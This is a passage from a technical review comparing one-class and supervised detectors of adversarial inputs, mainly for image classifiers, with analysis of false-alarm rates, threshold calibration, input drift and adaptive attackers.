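| BIM | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.064 |
| PGD | 0.964 | 0.845 | 0.119 |
| DeepFool | 0.896 | 0.749 | 0.147 |
| CW | 0.944 | 0.754 | 0.190 |
| Average | 0.959 | 0.844 | 0.115 |

The gap between one-class and supervised detectors is largest for DeepFool and CW, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The gap also varies by data set, at 0.066 on SVHN, 0.135 on CIFAR-10 and 0.146 on CIFAR-100.

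A likely reason for this gap is that the SVM can learn which layers matter for each attack, while the forest gives every layer the same chance of selection. Wójcik and colleagues found that FGSM already disturbs the early layers, while DeepFool, CW and PGD are most visible in the last ones. High dimension can't be the main reason, because there are only eight features. A path of eight splits has a 66% chance of using any particular feature, so the forest rarely overlooks an informative one completely.

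The SVM also benefits more from the weaker feature, the latent norm. Adding it to the reconstruction error raised the SVM's average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.959, but the forest's only from 0.839 to 0.844. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the latent norms alone gave the forest an AUROC of 0.462 for DeepFool and 0.498 for CW, which is no better than chance, while the SVM reached 0.644 and 0.781. The attacks evidently changed the norms in a consistent way without making them unusual, and a one-class detector can't use that kind of difference.

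Wójcik and colleagues also gave the SVM the complete latent codes (256 numbers for the DenseNet). Its average AUROC rose by only about 0.01, to 0.968. That score shows that the codes contained the signal needed to detect adversarial inputs. They didn't test the forest on the complete codes because, they say, the one-class methods they examined perform poorly when the feature space is large. They give no figures, so it is hard to say how poorly, or whether the cause was the number of features or the small share that carried the signal.

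One-class detectors can also differ greatly from each other. The study includes odds-testing, an earlier method that adds noise to an image and measures how the target model's outputs change. Its average AUROC was 0.972 for PGD, slightly better than the SVM's, but 0.490 for FGSM. A one-class detector can therefore match a supervised one on an attack that suits its features, yet do no better than chance on another.

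### Persistence diagrams

The smallest gap comes from a study that describes an image by the route it takes through the target model. Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, treat the model as a graph whose points are neurons. The strength of the edge between neurons u and v is

|activation of u × weight from u to v|

so every image produces its own set of strengths. Their hypothesis is that clean images mostly use a small number of well-trained edges, while adversarial images also make use of edges that training left almost unchanged. They therefore keep only the edges whose weights grew least during training. For a ResNet on SVHN, these are the lowest 27.5% in the last convolution and linear layers.

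A persistence diagram then summarises how these edges connect. The method adds the edges from strongest to weakest and records the edge strengths at which each connected group of neurons first appears and merges into an older group. For example, suppose neurons A, B, C and D form a chain, with strengths of 5 for A–B, 1 for B–C and 4 for C–D. The group A–B appears at 5 and never merges into an older one. The group C–D appears at 4 and merges into A–B at 1. If an attack strengthens B–C to 3, C–D merges at 3 instead, and its point in the diagram moves from (4, 1) to (4, 3).

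Goibert and colleagues compare whole diagrams with a kernel. They can use this kernel in an ordinary SVM trained on both clean and adversarial images, or in a one-class SVM trained only on clean images.

### LID and Mahalanobis distance

They compared persistence diagrams with two established sets of features. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It computes a score for each hidden layer by applying the earlier estimate of intrinsic dimension to the distances from an image's activations to their nearest clean neighbours.

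When an attack pushes an image away from the clean data, the image's LID tends to rise because its neighbours become almost equally distant from it. Suppose a clean image has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a LID of 1.7. If an attack moves the image 4 units in a direction perpendicular to all these neighbours, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.7, and the LID rises to 5.9. With so few neighbours, the estimate is very noisy. In the SVHN test, Goibert and colleagues' settings correspond to about seven or eight neighbours, far below the 100 or so at which the estimate is generally stable.

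The second set of features consists of Mahalanobis distances. Each layer's score is the distance to the nearest class average, computed with a covariance matrix estimated from clean training images.

Both methods therefore produce one score per layer, and the detector has to combine them. The usual supervised version does this with logistic regression:

Pr(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + β_L s_L)))

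Here s₁ to s_L are the layer scores, and the weights β are learned from labelled clean and adversarial images. Learned weights can make a large difference. Suppose four independent layer scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises only one of them, by 2. A detector that uses only that layer has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for one that adds all four scores.

Goibert and colleagues used SVMs instead of logistic regression, again with and without attack data. They report these results for PGD on SVHN, with 80% confidence intervals in brackets:

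| Features | One-class | Supervised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagram | 0.873 (0.851–0.902) | 0.884 (0.858–0.910) | 0.011 |
| LID | 0.776 (0.744–0.817) | 0.835 (0.799–0.870) | 0.059 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.712 (0.664–0.748) | 0.772 (0.737–0.811) | 0.060 |

They conclude that persistence diagrams depend less on attack data than the other features do. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. If the errors in the two AUROCs are independent, the gap could plausibly be from −0.03 to 0.05 for persistence diagrams and from 0.01 to 0.11 for LID, and these ranges overlap considerably. The table also covers only one attack on one target model, with a perturbation limit of 0.01, or less than 3 brightness levels.

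The one-class versions may not have avoided attack data entirely. Goibert and colleagues chose the share of edges and the LID settings by cross-validation, but don't say whether this involved adversarial images. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, they adapted the settings to each attack, which someone using a true one-class detector could not do.

The study also includes a control, "Raw Graph", which gives the SVM the strengths of the same edges as one long list of numbers. It was competitive with LID and Mahalanobis distances on small networks for greyscale images, but worked well only on simple models or attacks. Persistence diagrams built from the same edges did much better overall, so how a detector summarises its features can matter as much as which part of the network they come from.

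### ENAD: one-class parts in a supervised detector

Some detectors described as one-class still use attacks at a later stage. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2023) presents ENAD, which combines LID, Mahalanobis distances and one-class SVMs. For each layer of the target model, ENAD averages every channel over all positions in the image and fits a one-class SVM to the averages from clean training images. Applying the three methods to four layers of a DenseNet gives each image 12 scores.

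Up to this point the SVMs need no adversarial inputs, but ENAD then uses labelled attack data in three ways:

- It chooses the SVM settings ν and γ by how accurately they separate clean and adversarial validation images.
- It chooses the number of neighbours for LID, and a similar setting for the Mahalanobis method, by AUROC on the same images.
- It fits a logistic regression to labelled images to combine the scores.

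ENAD is therefore a supervised detector, and so is its "standalone" one-class SVM, which is tuned the same way and has its own logistic regression. That SVM was better than both LID and the Mahalanobis method in 12 of 24 combinations of data set, target model and attack, while the full ensemble came first in 21. Craighero and colleagues argue from the SVM's performance that one-class classifiers deserve more study. They may be right, but the result doesn't show how well a one-class classifier would work without attack data.

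One of their improvements needs no attack examples. Before fitting the SVM, they "whiten" the activations by rotating them into uncorrelated directions and dividing each by its standard deviation. An attack that moves an image by 0.2 in a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.1 then stands out as a shift of 2 standard deviations. For CW on CIFAR-10, whitening raised the SVM's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.902. This fits the earlier calculation, where shifts were easiest to detect in the directions where clean data varied least.

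Craighero and colleagues also measured how well each layer alone detected each attack. On a DenseNet, the middle layers were best for FGSM and the last layer was best for BIM, while the best layer for DeepFool and CW depended on the data set. They acknowledge that ENAD's learned weights are specific to the attack, which may make it less effective against other attacks.

### How much do better features help?

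Better features can make attack data less useful. In *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) fitted one-class detectors to a set of 45 features they call HEAD. Of these, 32 come from principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions in the pixel data and sorts them by how much clean images vary along each. Cheng and colleagues keep the 32 directions with the least variation, although the usual practice is to keep those with the most.

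The reasoning is short. Let λ be the variance of clean images along one of these directions, and suppose that an attack adds a change Δx that is independent of the image. The variance of adversarial images along that direction is then at most λ + ‖Δx‖², so its ratio to the clean variance is at most

1 + ‖Δx‖²/λ

If ‖Δx‖² = 0.01, the ratio can't exceed 1.01 when λ = 1, but it can reach 101 when λ = 0.0001.

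The other 13 features measure how sharply the target model's loss curves around the image, at the input and at a series of hidden layers. The full curvature matrix at the input has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Cheng and colleagues reduce the matrix at each layer to one number by summing the absolute values of its entries.

They averaged the AUROC over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with these results for one-class detectors:

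| Features | Number | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with the most clean variation | 32 | 0.500 |
| Directions with the least clean variation | 32 | 0.885 |
| Loss curvature | 13 | 0.860 |
| Both parts of HEAD | 45 | 0.949 |

The detectors in the first two rows use the same number of features, but one performs exactly at chance and the other detects most attacks. This is some of the clearest evidence that the number of features matters less than whether they carry the signal.

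Cheng and colleagues then trained neural networks on attacks, using LID, Mahalanobis and HEAD features in turn. These supervised detectors did better than the one-class versions with all three, but by a much smaller margin with HEAD. Like the topology study, this result suggests that how much performance a detector loses by training without attack data depends on the features.

The choice of one-class detector can have an even larger effect. With Mahalanobis features, a one-class SVM detected DeepFool on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.852, while a kernel density estimate had an AUROC of 0.603. A study that tested only the kernel density estimate would have greatly overestimated the benefit of supervised training.

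HEAD's results are probably somewhat optimistic. Cheng and colleagues reported the best performance from a search over kernels and settings, and they chose the number of features using results on the test attacks. The average also includes AutoAttack with a limit of 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels, which allows obvious changes. HEAD's AUROC was lower on DeepFool (0.846) and on an attack that alters a single pixel (0.825).

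### Attacks absent from the training data

Supervised detectors have done better in every comparison so far, but those comparisons assume that the defender knows the attack in advance. Wójcik and colleagues also trained their SVM on FGSM alone and tested it on three other attacks. The table compares this SVM's results with those of the SVMs trained on each attack and of the Isolation Forest, again averaged over six combinations of data set and target model.

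| Attack | SVM trained on this attack | SVM trained on FGSM | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.948 | 0.930 |
| DeepFool | 0.894 | 0.792 | 0.749 |
| CW | 0.968 | 0.914 | 0.754 |

The SVM's average advantage over the forest fell from 0.142 to 0.074 when the SVM was tested on an attack it had not seen in training. The forest did better than the FGSM-trained SVM in 6 of the 18 comparisons, including all three with a ResNet on SVHN. The SVM had the complete latent codes and the forest did not, so some of the SVM's remaining advantage may come from the extra information.

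FlowGuard (2026) compared a supervised network with an Isolation Forest for detecting attacks on multimodal language models, using the same four features for both. The supervised network beat the forest on the attacks it had trained on, but did much worse than the forest on two unseen collections.

One possible reason for the different outcomes is how closely the new attacks resemble the old ones. FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW all use gradients of the target model, so a detector trained on one may learn something that applies to the rest. In the earlier calculation with a shift spread over many features, suppose a supervised detector has learned the direction of one attack perfectly, and an unseen attack of the same size moves inputs in a direction that has a cosine of only 0.2 with the learned one. The supervised detector's AUROC is then 0.81. Distance from the clean mean gives 0.95 with 100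 features but 0.73 with 1,000, so the one-class detector does better with 100 features, but with 1,000 even a poorly aligned direction is more useful. If the new attack is perpendicular to the old one, the supervised detector does no better than chance.

How well a detector works therefore depends heavily on the attack used to train it. Craighero and colleagues generated high-confidence images with a version of CW limited in L∞. In a test with a DenseNet on SVHN, none of their detectors could recognise these images after training on FGSM, but training on DeepFool or ordinary CW worked better. FGSM needs the least computation, so a defender might well choose it for training.

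Craighero and colleagues also compared ENAD with JTLA, an unsupervised detector that computes anomaly scores layer by layer. ENAD did better in every test on known attacks, and in 7 of 12 tests when it was trained only on FGSM attacks and tested on others. JTLA may have been at a disadvantage in both sets of tests, because they gave it less training data than its designers had used and chose different layers.

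An unseen attack may also be made with a different model from the one being protected. Cheng and colleagues made adversarial images using a ResNet18 and tested them on detectors protecting a VGG16. On CIFAR-10, HEAD, trained without attack data, had an average AUROC of 0.914. Neural networks trained on attacks against the VGG16 reached 0.717 with LID features and 0.742 with Mahalanobis features.

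HEAD and the supervised detectors also use different features, and HEAD's advantage must come largely from its features rather than from one-class training. Cheng and colleagues used supervised versions of LID and Mahalanobis here because the one-class versions performed quite poorly and they wanted stronger competitors. Training on attacks evidently still helped with the LID and Mahalanobis features, even though the attacks came from another model.

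### Clean inputs absent from the training data

Clean inputs can also differ from those a detector was trained on, which affects some of the results above. In the experiments of Wójcik and colleagues, the "clean" test images included some with added random noise that the target model still classified correctly. The supervised SVM was trained on labelled noisy images, so it could learn to classify them as clean. The Isolation Forest was trained only on ordinary images, so it could be expected to treat noisy ones as unusual.

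Suppose anomaly scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, with a mean of 0 for ordinary clean images, 1 for noisy clean images and 2 for adversarial images. The AUROC is 0.92 against ordinary clean images and 0.76 against noisy ones. If half the clean test images are ordinary and half are noisy, the reported AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.84, even though the detector separates adversarial images from ordinary ones just as well.

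Some of the 0.115 gap may therefore come from the noisy images rather than the lack of attack data. Goibert and colleagues don't describe adding noisy images to their clean set, which may partly explain their smaller gaps. A fairer test would add noisy copies of clean images to the one-class detector's training data, which requires no attack data. But the detector would then accept a wider range of inputs, so it might miss more small attacks.

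### Comparisons between complete detectors

Most published comparisons are between detectors that differ in both features and training. Aldahdooh and colleagues rated detectors by the accuracy reported in their original papers. The top rating required an average detection rate of at least 90%. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the rated supervised detectors earned it, compared with one of the eight rated detectors that trained only on clean data. But Aldahdooh and colleagues warn that exact comparisons would be unfair because the original papers used different target models, data sets and attacks.

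Their own experiments tested eight detectors under the same conditions. In the CIFAR-10 figures that later appeared in AEAE's comparison, NIC was the best detector trained without attacks, and LID was the best supervised one. NIC's average TPR was five percentage points higher than LID's, but its FPR was also higher. If scores are roughly normal with equal spread, LID would catch about 85% of attacks at NIC's FPR, compared with NIC's 81.5%. NIC's apparent lead could therefore be entirely due to its threshold.

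Aldahdooh and colleagues also consider how long a detector takes to train, and note that very complex ones are inappropriate if the owner has to retrain them many times to include new attacks. A one-class detector does not need retraining for new attacks, though it may for new kinds of clean data.

### The results side by side

The table gives the supervised result minus the one-class result, so a positive gap means training on attacks helped. The 2020 to 2023 results are mostly of historical interest because they come from small images and older classifiers such as ResNet and DenseNet. The 2026 results are for multimodal language models, where many of the attacks are not small changes to pixels.

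| Study | Features | Attacks used to train the supervised detector | Metric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wójcik and colleagues, 2020 | Two per hidden layer | Same as in the test | Mean AUROC | +0.115 |
| Wójcik and colleagues, 2020 | Complete codes (supervised), two per layer (one-class) | FGSM only, tested on three others | Mean AUROC | +0.074 |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, 2021 | LID (supervised), NIC (one-class) | Included, but details vary by detector | Mean TPR, at different FPRs | −5 points |
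| Goibert and colleagues, 2022 | Persistence diagrams | Same as in the test | AUROC | +0.011 |
| Goibert and colleagues, 2022 | LID | Same as in the test | AUROC | +0.059 |
| Goibert and colleagues, 2022 | Mahalanobis | Same as in the test | AUROC | +0.060 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2022 | LID or Mahalanobis (supervised), HEAD (one-class) | Made on a different model | Mean AUROC, CIFAR-10 | −0.197 or −0.172 |
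| Craighero and colleagues, 2023 | ENAD (supervised), JTLA (one-class) | FGSM only, tested on others | Number of wins | 7 of 12 for the supervised detector |
| Yeon and colleagues, 2026 | FlowGuard's four | Same collection as in the test | AUROC | +0.067 |
| Yeon and colleagues, 2026 | FlowGuard's four | Different collection from the test | AUROC | −0.266 and −0.327 |

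## How far do the reported accuracies carry over to real use?

Many of the reported accuracies come from test sets with about as many adversarial inputs as clean ones. In ordinary use nearly every input is clean, so even a low false positive rate (FPR) can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Let π be the share of inputs that are adversarial. The share of alarms that are real, which is the detector's precision, is

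precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Liu and colleagues report an average TPR of 95.6% for AEAE on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 10%. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, then among a million inputs the detector would catch 956 of the 1,000 adversarial ones. It would also flag 99,900 clean ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms would be real.

Catching more attacks would hardly help, since even a TPR of 100% would raise this share only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to 0.956 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.1%. The table gives the share of real alarms for other cases, with the TPR fixed at 95.6%:

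| Adversarial inputs | FPR 10% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

The right-hand columns are optimistic, because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks.

Researchers in network intrusion detection have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that it is still unclear what a "low" rate means. According to Erbacher, the data-mining detectors of 2000 were not viable because none could get below a false alarm rate printed as 10³. This is presumably a misprint for 10⁻³, the same 0.1% as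 above.

A detector with low precision can still be useful, since an alarm may only send the input to a slower second check. At AEAE's rates, the detector raises about 100 false alarms and catches one attack in every 1,000 inputs. It is worth having if a missed attack does more harm than about 105 false alarms. That could easily be true for a bank's identity checks, but probably not for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

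### What F1 and AUROC leave out

On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, a detector with AEAE's average rates has a precision of 91% and an F1 of 93%. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, the same detector's F1 falls to 1.9%, although its TPR and FPR are unchanged.

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but it averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%. The range below 0.1% makes up only a thousandth of that average. Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC of 0.95 and behave very differently there:

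- One gives 90% of adversarial inputs a higher score than any clean input, and can't distinguish the other 10% from clean inputs. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR is 90%.
- The other has normally distributed scores with the same spread for both groups. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR is 22%.

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, uses a partial AUROC that counts only FPRs up to 20%. Rojas argues that higher rates are impractical and would skew the comparison. This is an improvement on the full AUROC, but 20% is still 200 times the rate needed here. The TPR at a stated low FPR would be more useful, provided the clean test set is large enough to measure that FPR.

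### Setting the threshold on held-out clean data

To calibrate a detector for an FPR of 0.1%, its owner can place the threshold so that it flags one in 1,000 held-out clean inputs, which played no part in fitting the detector. The difficulty is that very few of these inputs determine where the threshold goes. If the detector flags k of them, the relative error in the FPR is roughly 1/√k. The last column below gives the range that contains the true FPR nine times out of ten:

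| Held-out clean inputs | Number flagged | Likely true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.005% to 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

A thousand clean inputs are therefore the minimum, and getting the false positive rate (FPR) within a fifth of its target takes about 100,000. Checking an existing threshold can take fewer. If the threshold produces no false alarms on 3,000 new clean inputs, the owner can be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.1%.

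AEAE's CIFAR-10 test used only 100 clean images. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on a set that small, so the test could not have confirmed a rate of 0.1%.

These calculations treat the inputs as independent. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so 100,000 frames from one drive provide much less information than 100,000 separate photographs.

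### When clean inputs change

A threshold is reliable only while clean inputs resemble the ones used to set it. A new camera, a new group of users or a new topic can trigger a one-class detector as readily as an attack can.

Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to such drift. If clean scores are normally distributed and their average rises by one standard deviation, an FPR of 10% rises to 39%, about four times as high, while an FPR of 0.1% rises to 1.8%, or 18 times as high. With one adversarial input in 1,000 and a TPR of 95.6%, the share of alarms that are real at the stricter threshold falls from about half to 5%.

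A change that affects only a few inputs can also raise the overall FPR substantially. If 5% of images come from a new camera and the detector flags a tenth of those, the FPR rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues studied attacks on systems that monitor electric-vehicle chargers and the air in a clean room. They left statistical detectors out of their tests because these depend on the training data, while sensors drift and surroundings change. They also warn that harmless but unfamiliar inputs can cause false alarms, but don't measure how many.

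The tested detectors failed to generalize across different attacks and target models. The two data sets have only 6 and 11 features, so high-dimensional inputs probably didn't cause this failure. Training on a small set of slightly altered examples improved detection considerably.

Measuring false alarms on clean data from other sources can reveal this problem. Yeon and colleagues fitted FlowGuard to clean pairs from a single data set, then tested it on others that included harmless questions known to trigger refusals. This test is harder than one on held-out data from the original source, so its results are a better guide to real use.

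The owner can also recalibrate on recent inputs, or set a separate threshold for each camera or group of users. However, each separate threshold needs its own clean data, and recent inputs may include attacks. If 0.2% of recent inputs were adversarial and all scored higher than the clean ones, a new threshold that flags the top 0.1% would let half of such attacks through.

### A single attack: FGSM in driving video

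The choice of attack can affect a detector's results as much as the detector's design does. In *A Multi-Scale Isolation Forest Approach for Real-Time Detection and Filtering*, Abhulimhen, Begashaw and colleagues (2025) tested an Isolation Forest combined with a one-class SVM, for use on video from self-driving cars. They used only one attack, FGSM, with perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.2, or about 3 to 51 brightness levels. They report a precision of 98.2%, a recall of 97.5% and an AUROC of 0.995.

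FGSM is a favourable attack to test on, since AEAE also did much better against it than against DeepFool. In the driving study, the detection rate was 94.3% at the smallest perturbation limit and 99.8% at the largest. Abhulimhen and colleagues leave multi-step attacks to future work, so their results may not carry over to attacks that make smaller, better-aimed changes.

The high precision also depends on the mix of inputs. The data consists of 10,000 original images and 50,000 altered ones, and with that mix the reported precision and recall imply an FPR of 8.9%. At that FPR, precision would fall from 98.2% to about 1% if one image in 1,000 were adversarial. However, the true FPR is unclear, because the same figures imply an accuracy of 96.4%, while the reported accuracy is 98.7%. The reported accuracy would fit a test set in which about 30% of images were adversarial and the FPR was 0.8%.

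Abhulimhen and colleagues give counts for a 20-second sample video. The detector caught all 77 attacked frames and wrongly flagged 13 of the 122 clean ones, an FPR of 10.7%. At ten frames per second, this would mean about one false alarm per second of normal driving. They report an FPR of zero because they swap the two classes, counting the 109 correctly accepted clean frames as true positives.

Another problem is the forest's contamination setting, which the paper describes as the expected share of adversarial frames. That share was 39% in the sample video, but on a real road it is unknown and usually zero. A forest fitted to an attack-free video with contamination set to 39% would still flag 39% of the frames.

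They don't specify which features they gave the forest, so the study can't show whether the number of features affected its accuracy.

### Outside images: network traffic

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) report a much lower false positive rate in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The target model is an autoencoder that is trained on normal network traffic and treats traffic with a large reconstruction error as malicious. The PANDA attack changes the timing of malicious packets so that the autoencoder accepts them.

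They turn each group of 235 packets into an image with one row per packet and 235 columns, of which the first 32 encode the packet's timing. Their main detector computes

S = reconstruction error in the 32 timing columns / total reconstruction error

and flags the group if S is at least 0.160. For traffic from internet-connected cameras, S averaged about 0.04 on clean groups and 0.32 on adversarial ones.

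The detector raised 2 false alarms on 39,058 clean groups, a false positive rate of 0.005%, and its true positive rate was 99.7%. If one group in 1,000 were adversarial, about 95% of the detector's alarms would be correct. The test is large enough to measure such a low false positive rate, although groups recorded from the same devices are not fully independent.

The detector did much worse on some attacks than the average TPR suggests. On one brand of smart light bulb, the TPR was only 28% for port scans and 24% for service detection (two ways of probing a device for weak points). The detector missed only 111 groups in total, so these two cases make up at most about 154 of the 39,058 adversarial groups. They therefore hardly affect the average, but an attacker could concentrate on them.

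Bunzel and Siwakoti passed the adversarial traffic to the main detector directly from the computer's memory. When they saved it as ordinary packet files and read it back, rounding the timestamps undid much of the manipulation, and the autoencoder's errors returned almost to their original values. The 99.7% may therefore apply largely to traffic that couldn't cross a real network in that form.

Their other detector, an autoencoder trained only on clean packet timings, worked on the saved files. It had a TPR of 98.6%, but many of the attacks it caught might no longer have fooled the target model. Its threshold was set at the 99th percentile of clean errors, which should produce about 13 false alarms on the 1,342 clean groups in the test, but it produced only one. Fewer false alarms are better for the owner, but the difference shows that a threshold's false positive rate can change between data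 sets.

Both detectors focus on timing because PANDA changes nothing else. This raises the share of features that carry the signal, but it relies on knowing the attack. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attack on other packet fields could evade both detectors, and that other networks would probably need new thresholds. They also assume that the attacker does not know about the detectors.

### Attackers who know the detector

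FlowGuard's adaptive attacker imitated average clean features but did not optimise against the forest's score, and most of the other studies assume the attacker knows nothing about the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to check whether such results could plausibly hold against any attacker.

Tramèr treats the detector and the target model as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. He proves that anyone with such a system could build a classifier that never rejects an input and is equally robust at distance ε/2.

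Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, producing x′. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the system accepts x′, use its label.
2. If the system rejects x′, search for an image within ε/2 of x′ that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search can always succeed, because x itself is within range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and within that distance the system never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

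The search could take an impractically long time, which the proof doesn't take into account. The proof therefore lets us compare claims about detection with the best known results for classification, but doesn't give a practical way to build classifiers. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε, again if computing time is ignored.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. For example, one detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied 75% accuracy under attacks with an L2 size of 1.45, when the best classifier reached 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

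The same check applies to AEAE. Tramèr's upper limit on the system's error is the sum of the FPR, the share of attacks missed and the target model's error on clean images. For AEAE against FGSM, BIM and PGD at 16 brightness levels, this is 10% + 0% + 5.2%. If those results held for every attack of that size, they would imply a classifier at least 84.8% accurate under attacks of up to 8 levels. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 79% accuracy at 4 levels and 59% at 10. Newer classifiers may have narrowed the gap, but AEAE's perfect detection rates probably wouldn't hold against an adaptive attacker, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that they would.

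The argument would be weaker if a classifier with unlimited computing time were much easier to build than a practical one. Tramèr can't rule this out, but points to evidence that the main obstacle to robust classification is a lack of data, not computing power. The proof also requires a true measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks such as adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one area of the image completely. Nor can this check test the many published claims that give only an AUROC, because an AUROC alone puts no useful limit on the error.

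Rojas tested detectors against an attacker with full knowledge of both the detector and the target model. His own detector uses ten "student" networks, trained only on clean images to reproduce the features that a "teacher" network computes. The teacher has the same architecture as the target model. An image gets a high anomaly score if the students' features differ greatly from the teacher's or from each other's. To choose the best version of the detector, Rojas also used images attacked with FGSM, a step he considers useful but not necessary.

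The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, and succeeded only if the altered image both fooled the target model and passed the detector. With the detectors set to an FPR of 10%, the results depended mainly on the data set:

- On MNIST, the attack failed against every detector.
- On SVHN, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the student–teacher detector and almost always against the three others, which included LID and Mahalanobis distance.
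- On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it succeeded most of the time against every detector tested.

Results against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector predicted these outcomes poorly. In that easier test, the student–teacher detector was only slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on SVHN. Mahalanobis distance was clearly the best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it failed the harder test on both, as did the other detectors.

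The contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10 fits Tramèr's result. A detector robust to changes of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 would imply that a classifier robust to changes of about 0.05 (13 of 255 pixel levels) exists, but the best classifier in his comparison was only 44% accurate under changes of that size. On MNIST, an existing classifier was 94% accurate under changes of 0.25, so robust detection at 0.1 is much less surprising.

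In real use, attacks may succeed even more often than the 20% reported on SVHN. Rojas acknowledges that a longer search might find more successful attacks. Lowering the FPR from 10% to 0.1% would also make the detector accept more inputs, making it easier to evade.
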